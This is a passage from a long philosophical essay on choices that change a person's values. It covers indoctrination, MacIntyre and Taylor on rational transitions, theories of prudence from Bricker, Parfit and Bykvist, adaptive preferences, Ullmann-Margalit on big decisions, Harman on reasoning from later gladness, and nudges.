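Suppose Ines, who is lonely but loves her sister and her violin, joins a commune. The leader keeps new members short of sleep, takes away their phones and makes them confess their faults to the group every evening. Six months later, Ines cares only about the commune's mission. She has sold the violin and regards her love for her sister as selfish attachment.

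Ines can explain her old outlook too. She says she believed that she loved her sister because her family had taught her to confuse attachment with love, and that this confusion kept her lonely however many friends she had. The commune, she says, showed her the difference. She has explained how she could hold her old beliefs, how they misled her and why something had always puzzled her. She also describes the change as clearing up a confusion, much as Joe might. If the test requires only a story with these elements, Ines passes as easily as Martin.

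But MacIntyre and Taylor ask for more than that. Lutz quotes MacIntyre as requiring a "true dramatic narrative". Parts of Martin's story are easy to check. If Martin is right, his son can confirm it, and will probably lie less once he is no longer afraid. Ines's claim that her attachment was never love is much harder to check. If she still misses her sister, the leader can say that this only shows how deep the old blindness went.

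Taylor also requires that nobody could tell an equally plausible story in which the reverse change is the gain. The old Martin might have said that the new one had gone soft, but he still could not have explained the lies. But the old Ines could explain her conversion very well. A lonely person who is short of sleep and hears from nobody outside tends to believe what the people around her believe, whether or not it is true. If Ines left the commune and told this story, her departure would look like the gain.

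So the test can distinguish Martin from Ines if someone asks how each change came about. Taylor trusts his second look at the elephant because looking again usually improves his view. He would have no such reason to trust a drug that only gave him a strong feeling of clarity. Ines has that feeling, but exhaustion and isolation usually make people's judgement worse. She may even accept this in other matters, for example by refusing to sign a lease after a night without sleep. Her sister could then argue from something Ines already accepts.

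Gentler indoctrination is harder to identify. Ines relied on her leader's authority, but anyone who learns a science or a craft also relies on teachers. In *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith*, Early draws on MacIntyre's account to argue that committing to an authority can be rational, since nobody can reason outside every tradition. If Ines had grown up in the commune, well rested and among kind teachers, she might have acquired the same values without any obvious fault in the process. Bad conditions also don't rule out insight. A soldier who hasn't slept for several days may see for the first time what is wrong with a war.

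Ines's certainty does not show that she has failed to correct a mistake, even though MacIntyre expects people to accept that their new outlook may fail in turn. Emma is just as certain, and she has corrected a mistake. Martin's story is also open to doubt, because people who no longer understand an earlier outlook may explain only a caricature of it.

### Relativism and the source of the test

In *Charles Taylor on overcoming incommensurability*, Levy divides Taylor's case into an argument from the human condition and an argument from transitions. He allows that the first may succeed in the example Taylor chose, but argues that it doesn't generalise. He objects to the second on the grounds that a thoroughgoing relativist could accept all of Taylor's evidence.

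The relativist could agree, for instance, that exhaustion and isolation explain Ines's conversion. But the relativist would add that we count this against the conversion only because we share Ines's earlier view that people should make up their minds when they are rested and free to hear both sides. Someone in the commune might think that exhaustion breaks down pride and lets the truth in.

Levy's objection seems weaker in Martin's case, because the old Martin was puzzled by his son's lies and wanted his respect. By his own standards, he had got something wrong. But the relativist can separate what Martin learned about his son from his change of values. Another father could learn the same thing and be content that his son, though frightened, is obedient. Martin's discovery changes what he cares about because he already wanted more than obedience. Taylor can accept this, since all his arguments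 start from something the other person can't honestly reject, but he then has no argument to offer the other father.

Levy adds that even if Taylor's arguments succeeded in showing that adopting a practice is a gain, they would not show that someone who kept rejecting it was irrational.

MacIntyre holds that every standard of rationality belongs to some tradition, which creates a dilemma for his own test. If the test binds people in all traditions, it looks like an exception to his theory. If it belongs only to his tradition, outsiders seem free to ignore it, and he has not escaped relativism. *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (Seipel 2015) argues that this objection is mistaken.

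One could reply that the test relies on the losing side's standards. The Aristotelians at Padua already wanted to explain the cannonball's flight, so they did not need to borrow a standard from Galileo to see that they had failed. Besides, a standard developed in one place may apply elsewhere, as the rules of arithmetic do. This reply works well for traditions whose members can admit failure, but less well for the commune, where the leader treats every doubt as proof of the old blindness. Its members may never have the crisis that MacIntyre's test requires, and the better the indoctrination works, the less likely they are to have one.

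The woman deciding whether to have a child poses a different problem, because neither of her outlooks has to contain a mistake. As a parent, she might say that she used to overrate evenings with friends because she had never loved a child. Her earlier self might say that people who look after a baby day and night usually come to love it, whatever they have given up. Both could be right. Her new values might correct the old ones if she had been confused about what she wanted, as Joe was. But if she has only come to want different things, there is no error to correct, and neither MacIntyre nor Taylor gives her a way to decide whether her old or new values should count.

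## Theories of prudence for people whose desires change, 1980 to 2006

A theory of prudence is an account of what is best for a person over her whole life. Such a theory might help the prospective parent where MacIntyre and Taylor could not, because it does not require finding a mistake in either of her outlooks. Philosophers had worked on changing desires for decades before Paul's 2014 book, and Bykvist (2019) remarks in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences* that the book does not address their work.

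### Equal weight for every time

Many of these philosophers started from temporal neutrality, the view that no part of a person's life counts for more merely because of when it comes. Henry Sidgwick held in the nineteenth century that a prudent person cares equally about the present and later times. In 1970 Thomas Nagel argued that if a person will have a reason to do something later, she already has a reason to prepare for it. For example, someone who will need to speak Italian in six weeks has a reason to start learning it today. As Parfit (1984) points out in *Reasons and Persons*, a later event may count for less because it is less likely to happen, but not just because it is later.

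Giving every part of one's life equal weight is easy when the choice concerns a bad tooth. An hour of pain at the dentist's on Monday is better than ten hours of toothache at the weekend, and the patient can agree with that on any day. A prospective parent can give every year of her life equal weight and still not know what to do, because her later years will contain a parent's desires if she has the child and a child-free woman's if she does not. She also needs to know whether a desire she has in one year should count in judging how she lives in another.

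### Bricker's average over a life

In *Prudence*, Bricker (1980) judges a life by how well it satisfies the person's past, present and future desires taken together. He imagines a man who achieves every goal of his youth and in old age considers those goals worthless. For Bricker, neither the young man's view nor the old man's alone determines how prudent the life was. It would have been more prudent if it had satisfied both, and less prudent if it had satisfied neither.

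To combine a person's judgements from different times, Bricker supposes that at every moment the person has a utility for each whole life open to him, and averages these utilities from birth to death. Adding them would favour a longer life even for someone who never wanted one. In his example, a man with incurable cancer could live for 50 years, or for 51 with a final year of severe decline. In every year of either life, the man gives the longer life a utility of 100 and the shorter one 101. Adding would favour the longer life by 51 × 100 = 5,100 to 50 × 101 = 5,050. Averaging gives 100 for the longer life and 101 for the shorter one, which matches the man's constant preference.

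The different lives open to a person may also give him different desires. Bricker rates each life by the desires the person would have in that life. If U<sub>w</sub>(v) is the average utility that he gives to life v when he leads life w, then w is ideally prudent if U<sub>w</sub>(w) is at least as high as U<sub>v</sub>(v) for every other available life v. Bricker rejects judging all the lives by the desires the person actually ends up with, because of an imaginary pill that would turn a man into the willing slave of a wicked master. The slave would be miserable, but he would always prefer what happened to anything that might have happened instead, so by his own desires he would have chosen the best life available. On Bricker's theory, taking the pill comes last because the slave gives his own life a negative utility.

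In the parenthood example, suppose for simplicity that we count only the woman's years from 20 to 80. If she stays child-free, she rates that life 8 throughout. If she has a child at 30, she rates life as a parent 4 for the ten years before and 10 for the fifty years after, and the average is (10 × 4 + 50 × 10) ÷ 60 = 9. On Bricker's theory, she should then have the child. At 40 the average is (20 × 4 + 40 × 10) ÷ 60 = 8, which is a tie, and after 40 she should stay child-free. This seems strange, since at any age she would rate her remaining years 10 with a child and 8 without. The result depends on her age only because Bricker also counts the years in which she didn't want a child.

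### A desire the person has given up

Bricker doesn't count every past desire. Someone ordering a large dinner may want dessert but be too full to want it when it comes. She loses nothing by going without it, because she wanted it only on condition that she would still want it then.

Other desires have no such condition. A man devotes his life to writing a masterpiece that will make him famous after his death. Just as he finishes it, he falls fatally ill and calmly decides that he no longer cares about posthumous fame and would rather not publish. Nobody will ever find the manuscript unless he sends it to a publisher now. In his youth he would have refused to leave this decision to an altered later self, so Bricker counts the old desire. Because the man held it for decades and rejected it only in his last moments, the average presumably favours publication.

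Bricker mentions another conception of prudence, on which only present and future desires matter. On that view the man should clearly not publish. This is hard on his younger self, but it gives a more natural answer in the case of Blandine, another of Pettigrew's characters. She wanted for years to be a musician but has now lost interest in music and committed herself to particle physics. When friends invite her to join a band, it would be odd for her to accept for the sake of what she used to want. One difference is that the man can fulfil his old desire by posting a parcel, while Blandine would have to spend years on work she no longer cares about.

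### Changing oneself to fit the world

Bricker's rule has more radical consequences when a person can choose which desires to have. Bricker considers a would-be philosopher in New York whose only job offer is in the Black Hills of Wyoming. He dislikes the idea of country life and would go on disliking it if he stayed and drove a taxi. If he moved, he would soon prefer a rodeo to a symphony, and he would be far more satisfied with his life than if he had stayed. Bricker thinks he should move.

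The same reasoning seems to favour a complacency pill, which makes people satisfied with their lives whatever happens to them. Bricker considers giving a vote to all the people he might have become, most of whom would presumably find the pill abhorrent. He decides against it because for every mistake he might have made, there is a possible version of him who made it, and he sees no reason to care what those versions think. He answers instead that the contented person who had taken the pill might not be him, because he thinks a sharp enough change in a person's preferences amounts to death.

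That may be right about the pill, but Bricker doesn't explain how sharp a change has to be to count as death. The philosopher in Wyoming has also replaced many of his tastes, and if he has died too, the theory no longer favours moving there. Bricker suspects that survival comes in degrees, but leaves that to a fuller theory.

John Rawls had a broader complaint about people who would swap any of their aims for others that were easier to satisfy, whom he called "bare persons". *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, asks whether such people could really cherish those they love if they would abandon them for anything that brought more well-being. It also considers the reply that someone could accept this description of himself, since his attachments are his own to give up.

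### The Russian and his wife

Bricker treats a drastic change of preferences as a kind of death. In an example of Parfit's, a man asks his wife to treat the loss of his ideals this way. He is a young Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife's consent can revoke. He makes her promise not to consent, even if he asks her to. If he loses his ideals, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is "his corrupted later self". Years later his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document.

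Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. If the middle-aged man is the same person she made the promise to, he can release her. But she may feel that she gave her word to the young man, who is no longer there to release her. Parfit thinks it natural for her to see it this way. In his view, such questions depend on how strongly a person's earlier and later selves are connected, for instance by memories and intentions, and these connections can weaken over a lifetime.

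Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the case is more complex than Parfit supposes, and that living by Parfit's view might be far harder than he allows. Some difficulties are easy to imagine. If the young man no longer exists, his wife now lives with someone she never married. It is also unclear why the middle-aged man should have to pay the young man's debts, or what right the young man had to give away the middle-aged man's land.

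Readers may also find the example convincing partly because they sympathize with the peasants. Suppose the young man had despised them, feared he would grow generous with age, and made his wife promise to block any gift. Few people would think she had to keep that promise. If so, the young socialist's claim on her depends at least partly on the merits of his ideals, not only on his having held them when she promised.

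### Present aims and whole lives

Parfit also compares two theories of what a person has most reason to do. On the self-interest theory, she has most reason to do whatever would be best for her over her whole life. On the present-aim theory, she has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil the desires she has when she acts. The young Russian therefore has a strong reason to give the land away on the present-aim theory, even if he will be poorer and resent it for forty years.

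An obvious objection to the present-aim theory is that it excuses recklessness. A smoker who doesn't care what happens to her at seventy would have no reason to stop. Parfit's favoured version avoids this, because it allows that some desires are irrational and that others may be rationally required. He imagines a man who cares about pain in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony on Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday, though he knows the agony will feel just as bad on a Tuesday as on any other day. Parfit considers this irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse pain. A defender of present aims could similarly call the smoker irrational for not caring about her old age.

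Defenders of the self-interest theory can appeal to regret, since a smoker may well wish at seventy that she had stopped. Parfit replies that the theory is only partly neutral, because it requires her to give no special weight to the present but extra weight to her own good over other people's. He argues that if she may ask why she should sacrifice her own good for someone else's, she may also ask why she should sacrifice her present aims for later ones. Sidgwick had already noticed the similarity between these two questions.

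On the present-aim theory, the prospective parent should stay child-free, by 8 to 4. On the self-interest theory, the answer depends on what makes a life go well. Parfit leaves open whether this is happiness, desire fulfilment, or certain things that are good for people whether they want them or not. If it is happiness, she needs to find out which life would be happier. If it is desire fulfilment, she still needs something like Bricker's theory to combine her desires.

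The present-aim theory seems more plausible for the Russian than for the woman considering parenthood. He cares about what happens to the peasants, and his later indifference wouldn't make the land less useful to them. But if she objects to parenthood mainly because she would dislike the evenings at home, it matters a good deal that she would come to enjoy them.

### The fox and the grapes

Later enjoyment may also be a poor guide to what is good for a person. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) asks why a utilitarian, who judges outcomes by how far they satisfy people's wants, should trust wants that people have adjusted to their circumstances. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps him from the grapes, because he thinks they are sour anyway. But he thinks so only because he can't have them, so his opinion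 can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster called such wants adaptive preferences.

The main problem is that the fox's indifference to the grapes results from his having no choice. He is also wrong about the grapes, but he could have stopped wanting them while still believing they were sweet. He would then have made no mistake, and his indifference would have had the same cause.

A new parent who can no longer go out in the evening may likewise stop caring about going out. Some of her 10 for parenthood may come from this adjustment rather than from anything good about the life. This doesn't show she was wrong to have a child. A woman who stays child-free may also talk herself out of wanting what she has missed. The same doubt arises when people adapt to illness or disability.

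Not every preference that fits a person's situation deserves distrust. Stoics and Buddhists deliberately train themselves to want less, and many people admire them for it. Elster called this character planning and distinguished it from adaptation that happens without the person's knowledge. But people rarely plan all of their growth. A father may become more patient over the years without deciding to. Planning also doesn't remove every doubt. A woman whose husband forbids her to work might deliberately teach herself not to want a job, but her success would do little to justify the ban.

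*Sour grapes and character planning* (Bovens, 1992) argues that character planning leaves a person's preferences coherent, while sour grapes does not. The fox in the fable may still love sweet grapes in general and scorn only the bunch he can't reach. One could test for this mismatch by lowering the branch, or, for a parent who says she no longer cares for evenings out, by having her sister offer to babysit every Friday. But people who have adapted thoroughly enough will pass such tests, because all their other preferences have changed to match.

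### Choices that the person would regret either way

Bykvist's 2006 paper discusses choices that shape the chooser's preferences, particularly the case of a person who would regret either marrying or staying single. Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden later called choices like hers self-frustrating. Bykvist argues that she should consider how she would feel about each life while leading it, and that how she would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant.

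He stated the rule exactly in 2007, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*. One life is better for a person than another if she would favour the first while leading it more than she would favour the second while leading that one. A life she would favour is also better than one she would be indifferent to, and both are better than one she would dislike. Between two lives she would dislike, the better one is the one she would dislike less. Bykvist's numbers for a self-frustrating choice can represent the marriage case, with positive numbers for lives she favours and negative ones for lives she dislikes.

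| Her attitudes | Married life | Single life |
|---|---|---|
| If she marries | −2 | 0 |
| If she stays single | 8 | 6 |

The rule compares the −2 she would give to marriage as a married woman with the 6 she would give to single life as a single woman, so she should stay single. She will wish that she had married, but she will like her life, whereas she would dislike it if she married.

Bykvist answers the objection that regret itself makes a life worse by arguing that subtracting regret from a person's rating of her life would count it twice. Suppose she would give her present life 10 and another life 20, but would give the other life only 5 if she led it. Subtracting 10 points for regret would lower her present life to 0 and rank the other life above it. On Bykvist's view, though, her 10 is already her attitude to the whole life, including any regret in it.

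The rule can even favour a life that she would rank second no matter which life she led. Pettigrew defends this with an example about dessert. One pill makes him love lemon sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. Another makes him hate both, but chocolate slightly less. He can have the first pill followed by sorbet, or the second followed by chocolate. He would prefer chocolate after either pill, but he should obviously take the first pill and enjoy the sorbet.

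Bykvist has another reason not to rely on rankings. Suppose a person can choose among three lives, and that one life is better than another if she would prefer it no matter which of the two she was leading.

- If she leads A, she ranks them C, A, B.
- If she leads B, she ranks them A, B, C.
- If she leads C, she ranks them B, C, A.

A is then better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, the same kind of cycle Okasha found among scientific values.

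For the prospective parent, the rule compares the 10 she would give parenthood as a parent with the 8 she would give the child-free life if she remained child-free. It therefore favours having the child, and ignores the 4 she gives parenthood now. But the case doesn't strictly fit Bykvist's model, which assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, because she would have a parent's attitudes only after the child arrived. *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (2025) shows how much can depend on the attitudes a person has at other times. In its example, a person gives an earlier period of her life 10 while living it and −3 afterwards, and gives a later period −5 beforehand and 7 while living it. If only her attitudes during each period count, the periods score 10 and 7. If her attitudes at other times count too, they score 10 − 3 = 7 and 7 − 5 = 2.

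The result for parenthood also depends on 10 and 8 being on the same scale. Bykvist thinks such comparisons make sense, since people readily say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. He suggests measuring how far each attitude is from indifference, which gives the two scales a common zero. The woman would still need a common unit, unless she would like one life but not the other, or would be indifferent to one and dislike the other.

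Bykvist also considers only desires that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and assumes that the two lives are equally worthwhile in other respects. The restriction on desires would presumably exclude satisfaction from a complacency pill and the fox's indifference to the grapes. But the woman would then have to decide whether a parent's contentment was adaptive before using the rule. With her present values she may well suspect that it is, but as a parent she would probably say that she had learned what matters.

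## Ullmann-Margalit and Harman on whether later approval justifies a choice, from 2006

A woman who is unsure whether to have a child may decide to have one because she expects to be glad of it afterwards. She treats her future approval as a reason to act now, without comparing how much she would favour each life while leading it, as Bykvist's rule requires. The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Elizabeth Harman gave different reasons to distrust this reasoning. Ullmann-Margalit argued that when a choice changes the chooser's values, there is no single set of values by which to assess it. Harman argued that a person can be reasonably glad of a choice even though she should have chosen otherwise.

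### Opting, converting and drifting

In *Big Decisions* (2006), Ullmann-Margalit suggested that decision theory, like Newton's physics, works for middle-sized cases but not for very small or very large ones. Oxford University Press's *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* illustrates the idea with shopping. Planning the week's groceries is a middle-sized decision, and decision theory handles it well. Choosing among identical boxes of cornflakes is a small one, and the shopper has no reason to prefer any box. Very large decisions are those that change the person who makes them.

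Ullmann-Margalit called a big decision of this kind opting. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, an earlier version of the essay from 1984–85, gave it four marks:

- It is likely to transform the core of the person's beliefs and values.
- She cannot reverse it, or could do so only at a prohibitive cost.
- She knows that she has a real choice, and that it will change her for good.
- The option she rejects stays with her, and she may measure the success of her life against the life she did not lead.

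One of Ullmann-Margalit's examples is Edward VIII, who gave up the British throne for the woman he loved. A convert also goes through a deep and largely irrevocable change, but feels there is no other way, and usually comes to see the old life as wrong. Someone who drifts makes a series of decisions without noticing that they add up to a big one. She cites research suggesting that many criminals never decide on a life of crime but arrive at it in small steps.

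These labels depend on how the person sees the choice. Heinrich Heine became a Christian to remove an obstacle to his career, so he changed his religion without converting in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. She also speculated that people find opting hard to face, so they may pretend that a big decision is an ordinary one or dwell on one option until it seems inevitable.

### The man who became boring

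Ullmann-Margalit had heard of a man who hesitated to have children because all his friends had become boring when they did. He eventually had a child and became boring in just the way he had expected, but he was happy. She called him Old Person before the change and New Person after it. Old Person did not want to have New Person's preferences, but New Person approved of having them. Ullmann-Margalit responded to the question of whether he had chosen rightly by asking who was posing it, who was answering it, and on whose behalf.

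Ullmann-Margalit used the term "rationality base" for the beliefs and desires by which we assess a person's choice. Opting replaces a person's old base with a new one. The man became someone he had hoped never to be, judged by Old Person's standards, but he turned out fine by New Person's.

She also held that the new base cannot be known in advance. Someone who hears a weather forecast revises a few probabilities and can work out what follows for her other beliefs. Someone who opts changes how she assigns values and probabilities, which Ullmann-Margalit, like Kuhn, compared to a sudden switch in how one sees a drawing. But the man's story suggests that the problem can arise without this ignorance, since he predicted his new preferences correctly and the two bases still conflicted.

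Ullmann-Margalit did not conclude that people who opt are irrational, since that would imply that there is a rational way to opt. But she thought they might proceed reasonably by taking smaller, reversible steps. A couple can live together before they marry, and an academic with a job offer abroad can first go for a term. Nobody can have a child by reversible steps, though. Small steps may also change the person taking them. After a year abroad, the academic may judge the permanent job by values acquired there, which comes close to drifting.

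### Can anyone justify a choice of framework?

In *Changing one's mind*, Ben-Menahem (2020) examines a further argument from the 2006 essay, that reasons belong to some framework of beliefs and norms, so no reason can support the choice of the framework itself. Someone who tries to justify deduction has to use deduction. Likewise, someone deciding whether to be moral at all can't appeal to moral reasons, which would move her only if she had already decided to be moral. Ullmann-Margalit concluded that people make their most fundamental choices "in total freedom and without appeal to reasons". Kuhn's critics had raised much the same problem about scientific frameworks.

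Ben-Menahem agrees that people often make big decisions with little reasoning, but denies that logic forces them to. The argument that it does treats a person's deepest convictions as the axioms of a deductive system, which nobody can prove within the system. Ben-Menahem objects that real beliefs aren't structured this way, because people can't list them all or say where one ends and the next begins, and they often discover that a conviction they thought fundamental was quite superficial.

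People can also test their convictions by the consequences, as scientists test theories. Most people who gave up communism or life on a kibbutz questioned its foundations only after they saw where these had led. In another of Ben-Menahem's examples, a man who enjoys meat learns how much environmental damage cattle farming does and becomes a vegetarian. He then leaves the religion he was brought up in, because it demands animal sacrifice. Each step is reasonable by the views he holds when he takes it, though at the start he would never have considered leaving his religion. Even axioms are open to doubt, because a plainly false consequence gives people a reason to reconsider them.

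Ben-Menahem accepts that seeing a consequence as bad is already a value judgement, and so belongs to the framework, but sees no reason why people can't make such judgements rationally from within it. That seems right, and it is enough to refute the claim that reasons can never support a change of framework. But this kind of criticism applies to people whose present outlook is giving them trouble. The prospective parent may find nothing wrong with the consequences of her child-free values, and then it gives her no reason to abandon them.

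Ben-Menahem's discussion of ambivalence may help her more. Drawing on the philosopher Hili Razinsky, she argues that it is normal and rational for people to be drawn to different ways of life at once. A woman who already half wants a child has some of a parent's concerns and can reason from them. Old Person may have been in that position, since he eventually chose to have a child. Someone who feels no such pull has only her old rationality base to reason from, so Ullmann-Margalit's problem about the two bases remains.

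### "I'll be glad I did it"

Predicting one's later approval might seem to solve that problem, because it lets a person consult the new base in advance. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, begins with an evening on which she could either work on a paper or see a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad of it tomorrow, and decides to work. The general form of the reasoning is:

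1. If I do this, I will be glad I did it.
2. Therefore, I should do it.

To be glad, in this sense, is to prefer what happened to what would have happened otherwise. It need not involve feeling happy.

A fourteen-year-old girl could reason in the same way about having a baby. If she conceives now, she will love her child and will not wish she had waited, so she concludes that she should conceive now. Harman takes it as obvious that she should wait.

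The parents of a deaf baby could use the same argument. They can choose a cochlear implant, a device that would let their son understand speech. But deafness has shaped the characters and friendships of their deaf friends, who don't wish a doctor had cured them as babies. The parents expect that if they refuse the implant, they will love the deaf man their son becomes and be glad of their choice. They conclude that they should refuse it, which Harman thinks is also a mistake.

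Later gladness about a choice is sometimes confused, as when a drug makes someone ruin her life and feel delighted about it. But a woman who is glad she had a child at fourteen need not be confused. She can admit that she would have been a better mother at twenty-five, and that her life as a whole would have gone much better, and still prefer that her child exists. Harman considers this preference entirely reasonable.

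Like the prospective parent, the girl would be glad either way, because if she waited she would have a different child in her twenties and love that one. The reasoning therefore supports both conceiving now and waiting, so it must contain a mistake. Harman agrees, but thinks this does not explain what the mistake is. When people expect to be glad whichever option they choose, they often infer that both options are reasonable. The girl can't infer that, because having a baby at fourteen would not be a reasonable choice.

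Harman also argues that a person should not simply choose whatever would make her gladder. She gives the example of Mary, who has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. If Mary stops at four, she will be mildly glad that she was sensible. If she has a fifth, she will be intensely glad, because love produces stronger preferences than prudence does, and she will find the thought of that child's not existing unbearable.

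Mary's case doesn't count against Bykvist's rule, at least if she would rate the lives as follows. With four children, she would rate her life 8 and a life with five children 6. With five, she would rate her life 5 and a life without the fifth child −10. Her gladness is the difference between her ratings of the life she has and the life she missed, which is 2 with four children and 15 with five. Bykvist's rule compares only her ratings of the life she has in each case, 8 and 5, so it recommends stopping at four.

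### Why reasonable gladness can mislead

Harman thinks the arguments about the girl and the deaf baby depend on a principle called Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably expects that she will later have a reasonable preference for it and will by then be no worse at judging facts or values.

The corresponding principle for beliefs is more plausible. If someone knows that tomorrow, with more evidence, she will think rain likely, she should presumably think it likely today. Beliefs are always meant to be true, and the truth about the rain is the same on both days. But whether a preference is reasonable can depend on whom a person loves, and that changes. The girl does not yet have the child she will love as a mother, so she lacks what will make her later preference reasonable, even if she can foresee every detail. The parents of the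 deaf baby already love their son, but not yet as the man he might become.

Harman uses the same point against a more general argument that some deaf adults make. They are reasonably glad that nobody cured them. They infer that everyone should have preferred this outcome when they were babies, and therefore that nobody should cure deafness in any baby. Harman rejects the step from what is reasonable now to what was reasonable then. She thinks these adults are right to value the lives they have, and does not accuse them of sour grapes. She also thinks other people can share that attitude while choosing implants for their own children.

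Harman's view that the parents should choose the implant depends on the disputed claim that deafness limits a life in ways that deaf culture does not make up for. Someone who rejects this claim can still accept her criticism of reasoning from the son's later gladness. If he had the implant, he would probably grow up glad of that too. That gladness would justify the implant no more than a deaf man's gladness would justify refusing it, so the parents have to compare the two lives on other grounds.

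### Attachments and their causes

The mother in Harman's example is glad of a decision she should not have made. R. Jay Wallace discusses this kind of gladness in his 2013 book *The View from Here*. In *Précis of The View from Here*, Wallace (2016) explains that to affirm something is to prefer that it should not have been otherwise, and that anyone who does so is committed to affirming whatever was necessary for it. A young mother who affirms her child's existence must therefore affirm her decision to conceive. Wallace denies that her affirmation justifies the decision after the fact. He says the same about the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of the painter Gauguin, who abandoned his family and later could not regret it.

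The commitment can extend beyond a person's own decisions. Suppose a man's grandparents met in a refugee camp during a war, and neither he nor his daughter would exist without that war. On Wallace's account, the man's love for his daughter may commit him to affirming the war. Wallace draws the pessimistic conclusion that, for all we know, the attachments that give our lives meaning commit us to affirming atrocities. If that is right, affirming something must be very weak evidence that it was good, because nobody could defend the war by pointing to the man's love for his daughter.

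Golub, in *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, offers a way to avoid Wallace's conclusion in such cases. A man who would never have met his wife without an atrocity can recognise that, morally, it would have been better if the atrocity had not happened. It can still be reasonable for him, from the standpoint of his own interests, not to regret what he values in his life.

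Golub's main concern is a puzzle that arises even without a moral conflict. He believes he would have had a better life if his parents had moved from Romania to France when he was a child, yet he doesn't wish that they had. One reason is his attachment to his wife, his friends and his work in philosophy. Such attachments can't be the whole explanation, because people also affirm past hardships that had little value in themselves. Golub adds that certain events have made people who they are, and that they may reasonably be attached to that identity. He thinks these attitudes are permissible but not required, so another person in his position could reasonably regret having missed the life in France.

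He contrasts himself with Sonya, who applied to several doctoral programmes in economics and got into none. Months later, she has a dull office job and reasonably regrets the rejections. If she makes friends and finds work she cares about, she may one day be reasonably glad that she never went to graduate school. The rejections will still have been just as bad a way to start a career in economics. Golub therefore advises people to choose what is best rather than what they can expect not to regret.

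### Nudges that produce their own approval

Ullmann-Margalit observed that institutions could steer people's big decisions, for example by encouraging lawyers to work for a legal aid service instead of a corporation. A nudge is a gentle way to steer people that changes how they encounter their options without removing any, as when a cafeteria manager puts the healthy dishes at the top of the menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves". They must be able to approve of it afterwards, with full information and time to reflect.

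Sunstein and L. A. Paul raised an objection to this test in 2019. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, illustrates it with a person who prefers to remain child-free. The government nudges him into adopting, he bonds with the child, and he is delighted to have been nudged. The nudge passes the test, but only because it gave him the values by which he approves of it. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, add that the test may give no unique answer, since people may be happy whichever way they choose. A nudge towards staying child-free could also pass. They think welfare might decide the matter, despite serious doubts about whether such different lives can be compared.

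An obvious repair is to require approval beforehand as well. This would rule out the nudge towards adoption. It would also rule out nudging Deborah, another of Pettigrew's characters, to conceive now. She has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high risk of aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months, there will be no risk. The nudge would pass the original test because she would come to love that particular child, but she would reject it beforehand.

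Yet people can approve of a change both before and after it, even when it serves them badly. Pettigrew imagines someone who values parenthood at 128 and the child-free life at 120. If he adopts, he will value them at 12 and 8. He would welcome being nudged to adopt, both beforehand and afterwards, but he would end up with a life he values at 12 instead of one he values at 120, assuming the numbers are on one scale. Pettigrew's own test avoids this result by using a weighted average of the person's earlier and later utilities.

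### When later approval is evidence

Harman still thinks she was right to stay in and work on her paper. Working was the better option, and that fact explains both why she should do it and why she would be glad. In such cases, gladness is a sign that the choice was right. She lists several things that can spoil the inference:

- The gladness would be unreasonable.
- It would rest on misleading evidence.
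- It would come from love for someone.
- It would come from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

Later approval is evidence for a choice only if approval is more likely when the choice is right than when it is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that spending an evening working is as likely to be the right choice as the wrong one, and that people are glad of it 90% of the time when it is right and 20% when it is wrong. The chance that a glad person chose rightly is then 90 ÷ (90 + 20), or about 82%. Now suppose that young mothers are glad 95% of the time when having the child was right and 90% when it was wrong, because they love their children in either case. Starting again from even chances, the chance that a glad mother chose rightly is only 95 ÷ (95 + 90), or about 51%.

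In the same example, regret is more informative. Only 5% of the mothers who chose rightly have regrets, compared with 10% of those who chose wrongly, so regret raises the probability of a mistake from one-half to two-thirds. Harman leaves open whether there are reasonable aversions that mirror love and could make someone reasonably regret the right choice. If there are, regret can also mislead.

A change of values can also lead someone to approve of a choice without any new attachment to another person. In another of Harman's examples, someone who likes to challenge authority considers joining the Army Reserves in peacetime. Serving would make her respect authority more and come to value that respect. Harman denies that this gives her a reason to join, because the army would make recruits value its discipline whether or not it was good for them. It would be different if she also found that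 she slept better and worried less, because she already cares about those things.

The same distinction applies to the man who became boring. New Person's approval of his personality gives Old Person very little information, because Old Person already expected to acquire New Person's preferences. New Person's happiness may be more informative if Old Person had assumed that so dull a life would make him miserable. For the woman deciding whether to have a child, much of the approval she can predict will come from love for that particular child. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the particular child they have. That preference would be reasonable once she had the child, but it gives her little evidence beforehand that she should have one.

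This reasoning assumes that some fact apart from her approval makes one choice better, but there may be no such fact in the woman's case. Harman points out that if a good life consists in satisfying one's desires, as some theories hold, then satisfying her later desires would be part of what made the choice good. Her approval would then matter even though the change caused it, but she would again need something like Bricker's theory to combine it with her earlier desires.

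## Paul's argument that some changes cannot be evaluated in advance, 2014 to 2024

Harman doubted that a woman who expects to be glad of having a child should count that as a reason to have one. In the 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul made the more basic argument that such a woman can't know beforehand what life as a parent would be worth to her, and that many of life's largest choices have the same problem. Ullmann-Margalit had already held that people who make big decisions can't foresee the values they will end up with. Paul argued that some things can be learned only through experience, and that this makes such choices hard to evaluate even before any values change.

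### Dracula's offer

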